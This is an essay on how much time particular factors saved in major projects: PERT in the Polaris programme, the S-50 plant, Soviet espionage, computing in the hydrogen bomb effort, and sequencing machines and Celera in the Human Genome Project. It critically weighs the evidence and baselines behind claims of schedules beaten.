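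Sapolsky concluded that PERT had nothing directly to do with the technical success of Polaris. Managers in the Special Projects Office stopped resisting PERT when they realised that Raborn wanted "the facade, not the substance". PERT was valuable because it persuaded outsiders that the office had everything under control, which helped the office win money and priority and kept auditors away.

Interviews can be biased. Contractors disliked giving pessimistic estimates and having the Navy process their data, as Chao notes, so they had some reason to deny that PERT had helped them. Engineers may also prefer to credit engineering. But an independent recollection supports what the interviewees said. In *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990), Robert Hamilton, who had worked on Air Force projects, recalled being told on a tour of the Polaris office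 that PERT didn't help managers much, because they already knew their plans and problems, but that it was exceptionally good for presenting the programme to Congress.

PERT should be compared with the planning system the Special Projects Office already had, a management centre with charts that staff updated every week and used to brief the director. The office's own 1958 report found that some milestones were vague, that contractors and the Navy gave them different meanings, and that a small delay could go unnoticed even when it threatened something important later. PERT could have fixed some of these weaknesses. To show that it did, we would need dated examples in which managers acted on a PERT warning that the old charts had not shown, and a step on the critical path finished sooner.

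### Who benefits from the claim?

PERT gave the Navy a reputation for good management and its consultants at Booz Allen a product to sell. The company's *How PERT Transformed Project Management* still presents the method as part of its heritage, with a story about an analyst who sketched the plan on a hotel tablecloth. When the people making a claim benefit from it, the claim may still be true, but we need evidence from somebody else. The same applies to the 1953 estimates of how much time the United States had lost on the hydrogen bomb.

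Kelley and Walker also had an interest in praising their own method at DuPont, but they reported how long plant shutdowns took before and after its adoption. For Polaris, people mostly inferred PERT's effect from the programme's success. Laufer and Russell quote Russell Stout's summary of this reasoning, which is that Polaris succeeded and used PERT, so PERT must have been partly responsible. Every other tool the programme used, including the weekly charts, would deserve equal credit by that reasoning.

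Some people in government did not accept the publicity about PERT. *The myth of PERT* (Acquisition Talk, 2019) quotes a 1962 congressional hearing at which Budget Director David Bell called PERT an orderly way to plan a project's steps and added, "There is no magic in it." The congressman questioning him thought it "very sound in concept". Both could have been right, because a sound planning method may still save little time for managers who already know their schedules.

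Sapolsky denied only that PERT contributed directly, so it could still have saved time indirectly. If the charts prevented a budget cut or a long audit, they may also have prevented a delay. But in that case a convincing imitation of PERT would have saved just as much time, and the next-best alternative was some other impressive display. Polaris also had strong political support after Sputnik, independent of PERT. Nobody seems to have identified a particular cut or audit that PERT prevented, so there is no good basis for estimating this saving.

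### What can still be said for PERT

Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, returned to Sapolsky's study forty years later and agreed that PERT never played the role people generally claim for it. He wanted to know why researchers on project management had ignored this finding. He also argued that, besides calculating dates, planning tools can give different groups something shared to coordinate around, help a project win trust, and make the future seem more predictable.

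The best defence of PERT is that it helped people coordinate. Sapolsky's interviewees said they had not used the data it produced, but they might still have learned something from drawing the network of steps. Charles Enright, who used PERT at the aircraft and missile company Martin, thought one of its great strengths was that it forced people to think through which tasks depended on others. Hamilton found it most valuable for planning and less so for controlling work already under way. If Polaris engineers discovered a missing step while drawing a network, PERT saved time even if nobody read the computer's output.

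This is plausible, but it supports a much smaller saving than two years. It also suggests a different counterfactual, in which the engineers draw the same network by hand and never run it on a computer. Even PERT's inventors were modest at first: the abstract of their 1959 article, *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, mentions a test on one component, difficulties in implementation and "preliminary results".

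Chao's more recent defence of PERT credits it with speeding up Polaris and cites a reported 20–25% reduction in development time compared with earlier expectations. Like the two-year figure, this measures how far the whole programme beat an old schedule, so it doesn't isolate PERT's effect. Chao also warns against overestimating PERT's contribution.

The Defense Department later had a chance to collect better evidence. As Hamilton recalled, the Army, Navy and Air Force each tried a version of PERT/Cost, which tracked spending as well as time, on one of their programmes in the early 1960s. Hamilton's employer, MITRE, was to prepare the criteria for judging the versions. Before anyone had settled how to judge them, the department declared PERT/Cost a great success and required it for all acquisition programmes above a certain size. Even a completed trial could only have shown which version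 worked best, because all three programmes used some version of PERT/Cost.

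## What do the nuclear weapons programmes show?

Nuclear weapons programmes have unusually clear finish dates, because their main results are test explosions. Participants and historians have estimated how much different factors sped these programmes up or slowed them down. Their estimates range from seven days for an American factory to more than four years for a lack of government interest.

### The S-50 plant

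The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed uranium enriched in a rare isotope, or variant of the element. In mid-1944 it was still struggling to get enough from its two enrichment plants, K-25 and Y-12, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Philip Abelson had developed a simpler method for the US Navy that used little more than pipes, steam and cooling water. That June General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered a third plant, S-50, that would use Abelson's method.

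In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls that testimony to Congress credited S-50 with shortening the war by seven days. But he begins with "I think", and names no witness, committee or date. The foundation's profile of Abelson repeats the figure, but it relies on a 2002 interview with him, so it isn't independent evidence. Writers usually cite the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson (1962) for a more modest claim, that S-50 sped up production of the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by about a week. The claim about the length of the war may be a distorted version of this one.

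A week's delay to the uranium might not have prolonged the war by a week. The Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days after Hiroshima, used plutonium, which came from different plants. The Soviet Union was also about to attack Japan. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Stalin had set the attack for 10 August and, after Hiroshima, moved it forward by 48 hours. Without S-50, Japan would probably still have faced a plutonium bomb and a Soviet invasion at about the same time.

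Even a week's saving in uranium production seems small for S-50, which fed both of the other plants. From March 1945 all three worked in series, and S-50 raised the share of the useful isotope from 0.71% to 0.89%. If the later plants took in the same amount of uranium and recovered the same fraction of the isotope, their output would have risen by a factor of 0.89/0.71, or 1.25. In four months they would have produced five months' worth of material, saving a month. A saving of seven days in four months implies that output rose by only about 6%.

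The plant probably started too late to do better. Leaks held it to 10.5 pounds of product in October 1944. It made 12,730 pounds in June 1945, nearly a quarter of its total output, but that uranium still had to pass through the other plants before it could be used in a bomb. Construction began on 9 July 1944, and the first of the plant's 21 sections started running 69 days later, when about a third of the plant was ready. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's profile gives those 69 days as the time workers took to complete S-50, but the plant was not fully operational until March 1945.

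The method might have saved several weeks if the project had adopted it sooner. Early in 1943 advisers calculated that a plant using Abelson's method alone would produce no bomb material before 1946. One of them, Eger Murphree, suggested using it only for the first part of the enrichment, but the committee in charge rejected the idea. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, revived it in April 1944. Groves later wrote that if he had understood the method's possibilities, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant. The estimate of seven days saved, even if correct, therefore applies only to the plant that was built, which started late and leaked.

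Saving seven days could still have justified the plant's cost. Abelson estimated that the plant cost $25 million and the war about a billion dollars a day. Even if the war cost only a quarter of that, seven days would have been worth 70 times as much as the plant. Groves also didn't know in 1944 whether the other plants would work well enough. According to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, nobody could be sure of having enough uranium before the war ended, even with S-50 running. S-50 was partly insurance, since it might have saved months if K-25 had failed. It was therefore worth more when Groves ordered it than the time it turned out to save.

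### What did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. It had copied the American plutonium bomb, using information from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly two or three years. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Estimates based on American forecasts can be higher. Shortly before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so crediting the spies with the whole gap between that forecast and the test gives a saving of about four years.

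The first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, came about four years earlier than Washington had forecast and two years later than Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, had first promised. Neither number measures what the spies contributed. Crediting them with the four years would repeat the mistake people made about the Polaris missile, when they credited a planning method with beating an old schedule.

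A better approach is to ask which step determined when the programme finished. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough uranium. It knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a small mine in Czechoslovakia, but did not find large deposits in its zone of Germany until 1946. By 1951 the programme employed over 600,000 people, about half of whom were mining or looking for uranium.

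In 1945, Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Neustadt, Germany. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, said that according to Kurchatov this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. Holloway received this estimate second hand, and it covers only the reactor. The first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, may have come less than a year sooner as a result, because later problems with plutonium production shut a reactor down for a year.

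The stolen American design reached the Soviet Union in 1945, long before the Soviet programme had any plutonium to put in it. Los Alamos took about 28 months from opening to its first test. Its Soviet counterpart opened in the spring of 1946, and at the same pace would have had its own design by about the summer of 1948, a year before the actual Soviet test. On this estimate, the design work had slack, so copying the American design saved no time.

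But some design work might have had to wait for the plutonium. Fuchs warned the Soviet Union about a property of the metal that its scientists could not measure because they had no samples. American scientists had discovered this property in 1944, which forced a change of design, and they then needed about a year to make the new design work. Without the warning, Soviet scientists might also have lost about a year after their reactors began to produce plutonium. They also learned from the intelligence which ways of making bomb material looked promising, which could have saved time on the critical path.

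So uranium and plutonium determined the date, and design knowledge alone probably saved no more than about a year. For Holloway's estimate of two or three years to be right, the spies must also have shortened the work on reactors and factories. That is plausible, but Holloway gives no figure for it in the interview. He says only that Soviet physicists were good enough to have succeeded without the spies' information, though more slowly.

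Intelligence could also save time only if somebody acted on it. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a secret British report, which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and could be ready within a few years. The Soviet government did nothing with it. German armies were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small research project almost a year later, after a report that Germany was working on a bomb. He made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. That attack, which was public knowledge, may have brought the Soviet bomb forward by more than any stolen document did.

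Some intelligence may even have wasted time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen. The Soviet programme gave them to a group under Yakov Zeldovich but not to a second group, under Igor Tamm. The design Fuchs passed on never worked, while Andrei Sakharov, in Tamm's group, came up with the device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. The groups differed in other ways too, so this was hardly a controlled experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that secret information always helps.

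### The hydrogen bomb's critical problems

American scientists began thinking about a hydrogen bomb in 1941, when Enrico Fermi suggested it to Edward Teller. For most of the next decade, Teller and his colleagues at Los Alamos concentrated on a design called the Super. In January 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a new approach, which Teller and others developed into a two-stage weapon. The United States tested it in November 1952, in a shot named Mike.

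Anne Fitzpatrick, a historian who worked at Los Alamos and held a security clearance, wrote a dissertation on what delayed the programme. Its conclusion identifies several "critical problems", a term based on Thomas Hughes's idea of reverse salients.

**Computing.** In 1945 and 1946, Los Alamos ran a calculation for the Super as the first job on the electronic computer ENIAC. Fitzpatrick writes in *Teller's Technical Nemeses* that the calculation took up 95% of ENIAC's control capacity. The scientists still had to leave out several physical effects, and they did not learn whether the Super would work. They hoped for better machines by 1949 or 1950, but the laboratory's own computer, MANIAC, was not ready until the spring of 1952. John von Neumann, who was designing a similar machine at Princeton, estimated that 100 people calculating by hand would need four years to do the job.

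The Super needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, but the government had no plant designed to make it. For years scientists also underestimated how much they would need, partly because computing was scarce and ENIAC's results had been inconclusive.

**Staff.** *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, another chapter of the dissertation, reports that Los Alamos had 35 senior theorists in 1945 and 8 in 1946. By 1948 it had only 14 with weapons design experience. The army had built the town as a temporary wartime camp, so the laboratory had few houses to offer new recruits. It also lost many of the people who did calculations by hand, because most were scientists' wives who left with their husbands.

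**Aircraft.** Los Alamos expected the Super to weigh 10 to 15 tons. The only bomber that might have carried it was the B-36, which the air force did not fully deploy until 1951. Even then, the crew could not have escaped the explosion.

The hydrogen bomb had low priority until the Soviet atomic test of 1949. The government's scientific advisers saw it partly as a way to attract physicists to Los Alamos, and the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, allowed work on it only if it did not interfere with atomic bombs. In January 1950, after the Soviet test, President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The armed forces had still not formally asked for one by 1952.

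These problems could not all have delayed the first test in the same way. The lack of a suitable aircraft was not on the critical path, because the Mike device was far too large to be a practical weapon and the test did not need a bomber. But the aircraft problem may have reduced the armed forces' interest and so helped keep the priority low.

Priority also affected how computing time was used. The Los Alamos theorists completed only one large calculation on their punched-card machines in 1946 and two in 1947. Preparations for the 1948 atomic bomb tests then took all the machine time, leaving none for the hydrogen bomb. A historian could call this a shortage of computing or a decision about how to use it. A faster machine might just have done more calculations for atomic bombs.

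### Four years and five months

In 1953 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy tried to find out how much time the United States had lost in developing the hydrogen bomb. It had already concluded that a full programme started in 1946 would have produced one within a few years. Sterling Cole, one of its members, asked Teller, Bradbury, Fermi, von Neumann and several other scientists for their estimates.

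Teller replied that the country had lost four years and five months. His colleague John Wheeler said that a start in 1946 instead of 1950 should have put the programme four years ahead. Von Neumann gave no figure, but thought that scientists had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where they had left off in 1946. Bradbury was much less critical. He pointed out that the Super would have been an inefficient weapon and that the necessary computers had not existed in 1946. He wrote that the machines essential for calculating current weapons had been available only since 1951.

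Teller's figure of four years and five months is the time between September 1945, when by his account work practically stopped, and February 1950, when it resumed. It therefore counts every month without a full programme as a month's delay to the bomb. The table shows what else would have had to happen that much sooner.

| Event | Actual date | Date on Teller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam's proposal | January 1951 | August 1946 |
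| Completion of MANIAC | spring 1952 | late 1947 |
| Mike test | November 1952 | June 1948 |

A presidential order in 1945 could have kept more theorists at Los Alamos, and perhaps led to the new idea sooner. It is much less likely that an order could have produced MANIAC by 1947, when computer builders were still struggling to get any such machine working. The programme lost far less than four years if the computers were as necessary as Bradbury claimed, but Teller could be closer to the truth if they were merely useful.

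None of these witnesses was neutral. Teller had spent much of 1952 persuading the air force and Congress that Los Alamos was too slow and that the country needed a second weapons laboratory, which the government set up that year. The historian Chuck Hansen, whom Fitzpatrick cites, noticed that Teller's reply also left out that he had moved away from Los Alamos in 1946 and had suggested in 1947 putting off work on the Super for two years. Bradbury was defending his own laboratory, and he could hardly be blamed for a lack of computers.

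Fitzpatrick thinks the argument misled later historians. They ask why the hydrogen bomb took so long, which assumes that somebody knows how long it should have taken. The bomb took about eleven years from Fermi's idea but less than three from Truman's announcement, so a historian counting from the announcement could just as reasonably ask why it was so quick. The atomic bomb is a poor benchmark because it was an easier problem and had a wartime deadline, more people and the country's full support. Abelson thought the urgency of war had made such projects about ten times faster than in peacetime.

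### Did computing slow the programme?

Fitzpatrick's dissertation calls computing an "overwhelming critical problem" for the designs Los Alamos was pursuing. But it rejects the claims that computing was an obstacle to every kind of hydrogen bomb and that it slowed the programme as a whole. The article *Teller's Technical Nemeses* is hard to reconcile with this, since it says the bomb took so long mainly because of a lack of computing power.

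The two can be partly reconciled, because the Super was much harder to calculate than the weapon that replaced it. Nobody completed a full calculation of the Super until the late 1960s, on machines far more powerful than any available in 1952. Limited computing power therefore delayed a definite answer about the Super by well over a decade. That delay hardly matters if the finish date is that of the first successful hydrogen bomb, because the programme switched to a design that was easier to calculate.

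Part of Fitzpatrick's evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Sakharov recalled that secret teams of mathematicians in Moscow did the calculations for the 1953 test. They first had to find methods that small errors would not ruin and that did not take too much work. The remaining arithmetic was almost mechanical but very slow. "Brigades of human calculators" did it at first, and computers took over later.

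The 1953 Soviet device shows that people could build one kind of thermonuclear device with little or no help from fast computers, but not that they could have built the American one, Mike, that way. The Soviet device got more of its energy from fission than from fusion, and historians still disagree about whether to call it a hydrogen bomb. Its design also could not be scaled up indefinitely. The fair comparison with Mike is the first Soviet two-stage test, in November 1955, and Sakharov says Soviet use of computers grew faster after 1953. So the Soviet Union probably had computers to help by the time it matched the American achievement.

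Fitzpatrick could not examine this difference in detail. Government secrecy rules barred her from discussing the technical details of Russian weapons, and reviewers had to clear every chapter before publication. She wrote that judging how long the two programmes took would require a proper comparison, which nobody had yet made.

The Soviet case is better evidence about an approach the Americans did not take. In 1946 Teller proposed an alternative to the Super called the Alarm Clock, and Holloway says Sakharov's idea was a little like it. Perhaps Los Alamos could have pursued something similar with human calculators. But a later version of the Alarm Clock needed a fuel that no American plant produced, and the government did not order the design of such a plant until 1951. Fermi warned that the shortage would delay a test by two years, and the United States did not test an Alarm Clock until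 1954. At least by then, better computers alone would not have made this approach quick.

*Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that Los Alamos, like the Soviet programme, relied on human calculators throughout the war, and that it kept using them until the mid-1950s. Histories of the laboratory rarely mention them after the punched-card machines arrive. Lewis argues that this is partly because people who had worked with the machines wrote the early accounts. Anyone who relies on those accounts may underestimate what people could do by hand, and so overestimate how much time the machines saved.

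For the Super, though, hand calculation was not a practical option at Los Alamos. Von Neumann's estimate comes to 400 person-years, and the laboratory had no way to house another 100 people. Even when more money arrived in 1950, nobody proposed hiring them, apparently because everyone expected the new computers to do the job. The Soviet government could assign the work to several institutes in Moscow. Los Alamos therefore had a worse alternative to the computer, so the same machine would have saved more time there than in Moscow.

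The way the Super lost its backers is stronger evidence for Fitzpatrick's verdict. In 1950 Ulam and the mathematician Cornelius Everett, with a few helpers, did a simplified calculation using slide rules and human calculators, and the results looked bad for the Super. A second group then ran the problem on ENIAC, and almost everyone who examined the results, except Teller and Wheeler, concluded that there was no practical way to ignite the Super. Slide rules, human calculators and ENIAC had all been available in 1946.

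Los Alamos might therefore have given up on the Super several years earlier, without better machines, if more people had worked on the question. They might have needed better methods or data than they had in 1946, so they might not have reached the same answer straight away. The new idea might not have followed either. But Ulam proposed it within about a year of these discouraging results, which suggests that keeping to a failing design for so long delayed it. This supports Teller's complaint that the country neglected the problem, although Teller was the Super's most stubborn defender.

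Computers did matter once the new design existed, but they had less time to save, because only 22 months passed between Ulam's proposal and the Mike test. Wheeler's group at Princeton did calculations on whatever electronic machines it could get, and MANIAC contributed in the last few months. Faster computers could have saved only part of those 22 months, because engineers also had to build the device and prepare the test site. Without any electronic computers, the test might have been delayed by more than 22 months, but nobody seems to have estimated how much hand calculation the new design would have required.

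### Five countries

Another approach is to compare the five countries that are generally accepted to have tested both fission and hydrogen bombs. India and North Korea also announced hydrogen bomb tests, in 1998 and 2017, but both claims are disputed. The table gives the time from each country's first fission test to its first successful full-scale test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Years between |
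|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

If computing had determined how long a programme took, the countries that started later should have finished in less time, because computers improved greatly between 1945 and 1968. China fits this pattern, but France took longer than the United States, even though its scientists could use far better computers than ENIAC and knew that other countries had already succeeded.

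The intervals also depend on which events we count as the start and finish. Chinese scientists began studying hydrogen bombs around the end of 1960, almost four years before their country's first fission test. If we count from the start of that work, the Chinese interval is about six and a half years. Britain tested a two-stage device in May 1957, but its yield was disappointing. Counting that test as the finish would shorten the British interval by six months.

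Even with perfect dates, five cases would be too few to isolate the effect of computing. The countries differed in computing, supplies of material, number of scientists, political priority and what they knew about earlier bombs. A statistical model with a constant and four of these factors can fit five intervals exactly, regardless of what determined their lengths, so a perfect fit would not be evidence about computing's effect.

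The programmes also influenced each other. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 led to Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Within about a month of Truman's announcement, Stalin had signed orders for a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Holloway thinks that the American tests of 1954 prompted Soviet scientists to find their own two-stage design. If a lack of computers had delayed the Mike test by two years, the American tests of 1954 would probably have come later too, and so might the Soviet test of 1955. The gap between the two countries might have barely changed, and a historian comparing them could have concluded that computers made no difference.

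## Did new sequencing machines or a rival finish the human genome early?

On 14 April 2003 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, an international programme to read the full sequence of human DNA, announced that they had finished. NHGRI and DOE's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), a press release from the American agencies in charge, reports that they finished two and a half years before the date given to Congress. The project cost $2.7 billion instead of the expected $3 billion.

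The project finished two and a half years ahead of its published plans. People usually credit either the automatic sequencing machines of the late 1990s or Celera, a company that set out in 1998 to finish first. But the two and a half years equal the time saved only if the project would otherwise have kept to its plans.

### How laboratories read a genome

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called *bases*, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred bases in a row. Laboratories therefore used *shotgun sequencing*, in which they broke up many copies of the DNA at random, read the fragments, and had a computer join the ones that overlapped.

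Random fragments miss some places, so laboratories read each stretch several times. Tenfold *coverage* means the reads add up to ten times the length of the DNA. Gaps and errors remain, and fixing them is a slower job called *finishing*.

The public project first divided the genome into pieces of about 170,000 bases, worked out where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces by the shotgun method. Celera applied the method to the whole genome at once. This avoided the mapping but made the assembly harder, because much of the genome is repetitive and a computer can easily join fragments from different places.

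### What the plans promised

In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the project's first joint plan, NIH and DOE expected the work to take "at least fifteen years". They put off sequencing the whole genome until the cost became reasonable. Sequencing then cost $2 to $5 per finished base, or $6–15 billion for all 3 billion bases, which was at least twice the budget for the entire project. The agencies wanted the cost to fall below 50 cents per base.

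Three years later, Collins and Galas, in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, warned that laboratories would still be too slow to sequence the whole genome. They estimated that finishing by 2005 would take $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately. In October 1998 the agencies set new targets of a draft covering 90% of the genome in 2001 and a complete sequence in 2003, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights*.

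| Plan | Goal | Planned date | Actual date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Complete sequence | 2005 or later | April 2003 | at least 2½ years early |
| 1993 | Complete sequence | 2005, with extra money | April 2003 | about 2½ years early |
| 1998 | Complete sequence | end of 2003 | April 2003 | 8 months early |
| 1998 | Draft | end of 2001 | June 2000 | 18 months early |

The start date is also open to argument. The fifteen years are counted from October 1990, but according to the agencies, Congress launched the project with its first money in the 1988 fiscal year. Fifteen years from the start of that fiscal year ended in autumn 2002, which would make the project about six months late. Leaving out 1988 to 1990 is defensible, because the agencies described those years as a period for getting organised, but whether the project finished early depends on that choice.

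### Cheaper and faster machines

In 1990 one person with one machine could produce about 2,000 finished bases a day. At that rate, 400 machines running 250 days a year would have sequenced the genome in 15 years. *Human Genome Research*, a later official summary, agrees that the technology of the early 1990s could have sequenced the genome, but says it would have been unacceptably expensive and slow.

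By October 1998 the price of sequencing had fallen to about 50 cents a base, and laboratories could sequence about 90 million bases a year. Laboratories worldwide had sequenced 291 million bases of human and other DNA, compared with the 80 million that the 1993 plan had set as the goal for that date. So the project was well ahead of its plan before Celera had sequenced any of the human genome or laboratories had the new machines in large numbers. But only about 6% of the human sequence was finished.

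The older machines separated DNA fragments in flat slabs of gel, which technicians had to prepare and load. The new ones used *capillaries*, thin tubes that the machine could fill and load by itself. Celera had 300 of one such model, the ABI PRISM 3700, according to *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001). *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Celera's own account, reports that these machines produced 14.8 billion bases in nine months, or about 180,000 a day per machine.

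That is 90 times the 1990 figure, but it compares raw bases with finished ones. If finished sequence needs tenfold coverage, each machine read enough for 18,000 finished bases a day, nine times the 1990 rate, and people still had to do the finishing work.

The machines mainly sped up the reading of DNA. The public draft of June 2000 had about 150,000 gaps, and only 28% of it was finished. Reducing the gaps to fewer than 400 took almost three more years. Laboratories also became much faster at producing finished sequence. By November 2002 they could produce more than 1,400 million bases a year for less than 9 cents each, compared with a 1998 target of 500 million at 25 cents.

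The falling price of sequencing mostly reflects better machines, robots and larger laboratories, so it would be a mistake to count it as a further cause.

### Software and money

Better assembly software let Celera skip the mapping. Skipping it would have saved the public project little money, since its leaders estimated that mapping and preparing DNA fragments made up less than 10% of the total cost. It might not have saved much time either, because by October 1998 the project had already mapped 52,000 landmarks on the genome, exceeding its goal of 30,000.

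The effect of funding is harder to assess. The early plans assumed $200 million a year, adjusted for inflation. According to the Human Genome Project's own account, Congress had not provided that much in any year through fiscal 1994, when the budget was about $170 million. Collins and Galas had put that year's needs at $247 million. More money probably helped after 1998, but the total cost was below the original estimate.

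The $2.7 billion covers only what the two American agencies paid. In 1998 they expected laboratories abroad to produce 30–40% of the sequence, with the largest foreign contribution coming from Britain's Sanger Centre, funded by the Wellcome Trust, a charity. An American plan is therefore a poor baseline for a result that other countries also funded.

### Did Celera make the public project hurry?

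In May 1998 Celera's founders announced that they would sequence the genome within three years, four years before the public deadline. Five months later, the public project brought its own dates forward. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described this at the time as a response to Celera. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, a later history, says that Celera's announcement led the project to ask for more money and prioritise a rough draft.

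In the official explanation, Oak Ridge instead attributes the new completion date to better technology, experience with pilot projects and the work of foreign partners, and does not mention Celera.

The case for Celera's influence is strongest for the draft, which was a new priority with almost the same target date as Celera's. It is weaker for the finished sequence, because the public project was already expanding. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, describes a competition for pilot grants that began around 1995 and aimed to sequence about 3% of the genome before more laboratories joined. The agencies also spent about a year working on new goals before publishing them, and discussed a version at a public meeting in May 1998, the same month as Celera's announcement.

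### Were there really two genomes?

Celera's finish date is not good evidence of when the world would have had a draft genome without the public project, because Celera also used the public project's data. The public laboratories posted their sequence online within a day of producing it. Celera cut this sequence into overlapping 550-base pieces and fed them into its software with its own reads.

In 2002, three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had neither produced an independent genome nor properly tested its method. They argued that the pieces of public sequence Celera used overlapped so neatly that a computer could reassemble the public sequence from them. They tested this on chromosome 22, which was already finished. From neatly cut pieces with twofold coverage, software rebuilt the chromosome with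 half of it in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With random reads, the figure was only 11,000, even at fivefold coverage. Celera had also used public maps to place its sequence on the chromosomes.

In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and other Celera scientists called this reasoning flawed. They said they had started from 677,708 separate fragments of public sequence, not from the assembled public genome, and had used Celera's own 27 million reads to put the fragments in order. The reads came in pairs from the two ends of longer pieces of DNA, so each pair showed roughly how far apart two sequences were.

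They also thought the test on chromosome 22 was too easy. When they repeated it with the rest of the genome included and allowed for errors in the data, the figure of 421,000 fell to about 20,000. But they accepted that neither of their published assemblies relied purely on the whole-genome method. Adams, Sutton and colleagues were still arguing the point a year later in *The independence of our genome assemblies* (2003).

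Better evidence came in 2004, when *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues) described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 without the shredded public sequence. It used Celera's own reads and 104,000 pairs of short public reads, and matched 92.7% of the 2003 public reference sequence, though with more than 200,000 gaps. Craig Venter, who had led Celera, said he hoped this would end "all this whining" about the public data (Holding, 2004, *Celera defends human sequence*).

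So Celera could have made a useful draft almost alone, but perhaps not as soon. The new assembly came 13 months after Celera's first combined one, and it used improved software. Venter had originally expected to need tenfold coverage, but Celera stopped at about fivefold. Sequencing the rest at the same pace would have taken almost nine more months. The public data therefore probably saved Celera up to about a year.

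We can't infer from the race when a finished sequence would have come without the public project, because Celera stopped sequencing when it had a draft. We also can't infer how much the new machines contributed, because public laboratories bought them too. The company that made the ABI PRISM 3700 had set up Celera, so without the machine there might have been no race. The race model with independent teams doesn't fit this case, because the public project hurried in response to Celera and Celera used the public project's data.

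### Why the plan is a weak baseline

The 1990 planners already expected better tools. They needed the price per base to fall by at least three-quarters, and they named capillaries as one of the methods that might achieve this. Their 2005 finish date therefore assumed much better machines. As with Polaris, beating the schedule doesn't show how much time the new machines saved. To estimate that, we would need a forecast that left them out, and nobody seems to have made one.

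The planners may also have been too cautious or too hopeful in choosing 2005. Officials asking Congress for fifteen years of funding have a reason to choose a date they can beat. But Collins and Galas doubted in 1993 that the project could finish by then without a large increase in spending, so an honest forecast that year might have been later.

Finally, the goal changed. The 1990 plan called for the complete sequence of human DNA, but by 2003 the official goal was to sequence 95% of the part that contains genes, at 99.99% accuracy. The project reached 99% of that part. According to *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly*, the project set out to sequence only the *euchromatin*, the less tightly packed DNA that holds most genes and makes up about 90% of the genome. The rest was too repetitive for the machines of the time to sequence reliably.

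Another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published the first gapless human genome in 2022, using machines that read much longer stretches of DNA, and added the Y chromosome in 2023. The sequence was about 17 years late by the literal wording of the 1990 plan. The narrower goal was sensible because the missing parts seemed to contain very few genes, but an estimate of time saved has to use the same goal for both dates. Extending the earlier trend in price or output would avoid some of these problems but introduce others.

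### When an early result comes with restrictions

From 2001 Celera let academics use its sequence free for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence to sell anything based on it, and drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for access to the data. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, and the project had done this for every gene by 2003.

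Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera was the first to sequence 1,682. By 2009, these genes averaged 1.2 publications linking them to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

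Part of this difference arose because some public laboratories had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, which left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time, and found that publications increased once the restrictions ended. Williams estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

Another comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes came first. The genes restricted for an extra year eventually got about as many new publications a year as the others, but knowledge about them stayed behind. The data are consistent with the extra year of restrictions permanently setting research back by a year, but can't prove that the loss was exactly a year. If it was, having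 a gene's sequence early under these terms did very little to help later research.

Williams compares the genes Celera restricted with a hypothetical case in which the same genes were free to everyone from the start. Without Celera, those genes would not have been public in 2001 either, so the study doesn't show that Celera delayed research overall. Williams points out that research in general may have gained if Celera made the whole genome arrive sooner. When a tool produces results early, the date other researchers can freely use them may matter more than the date they are first produced.

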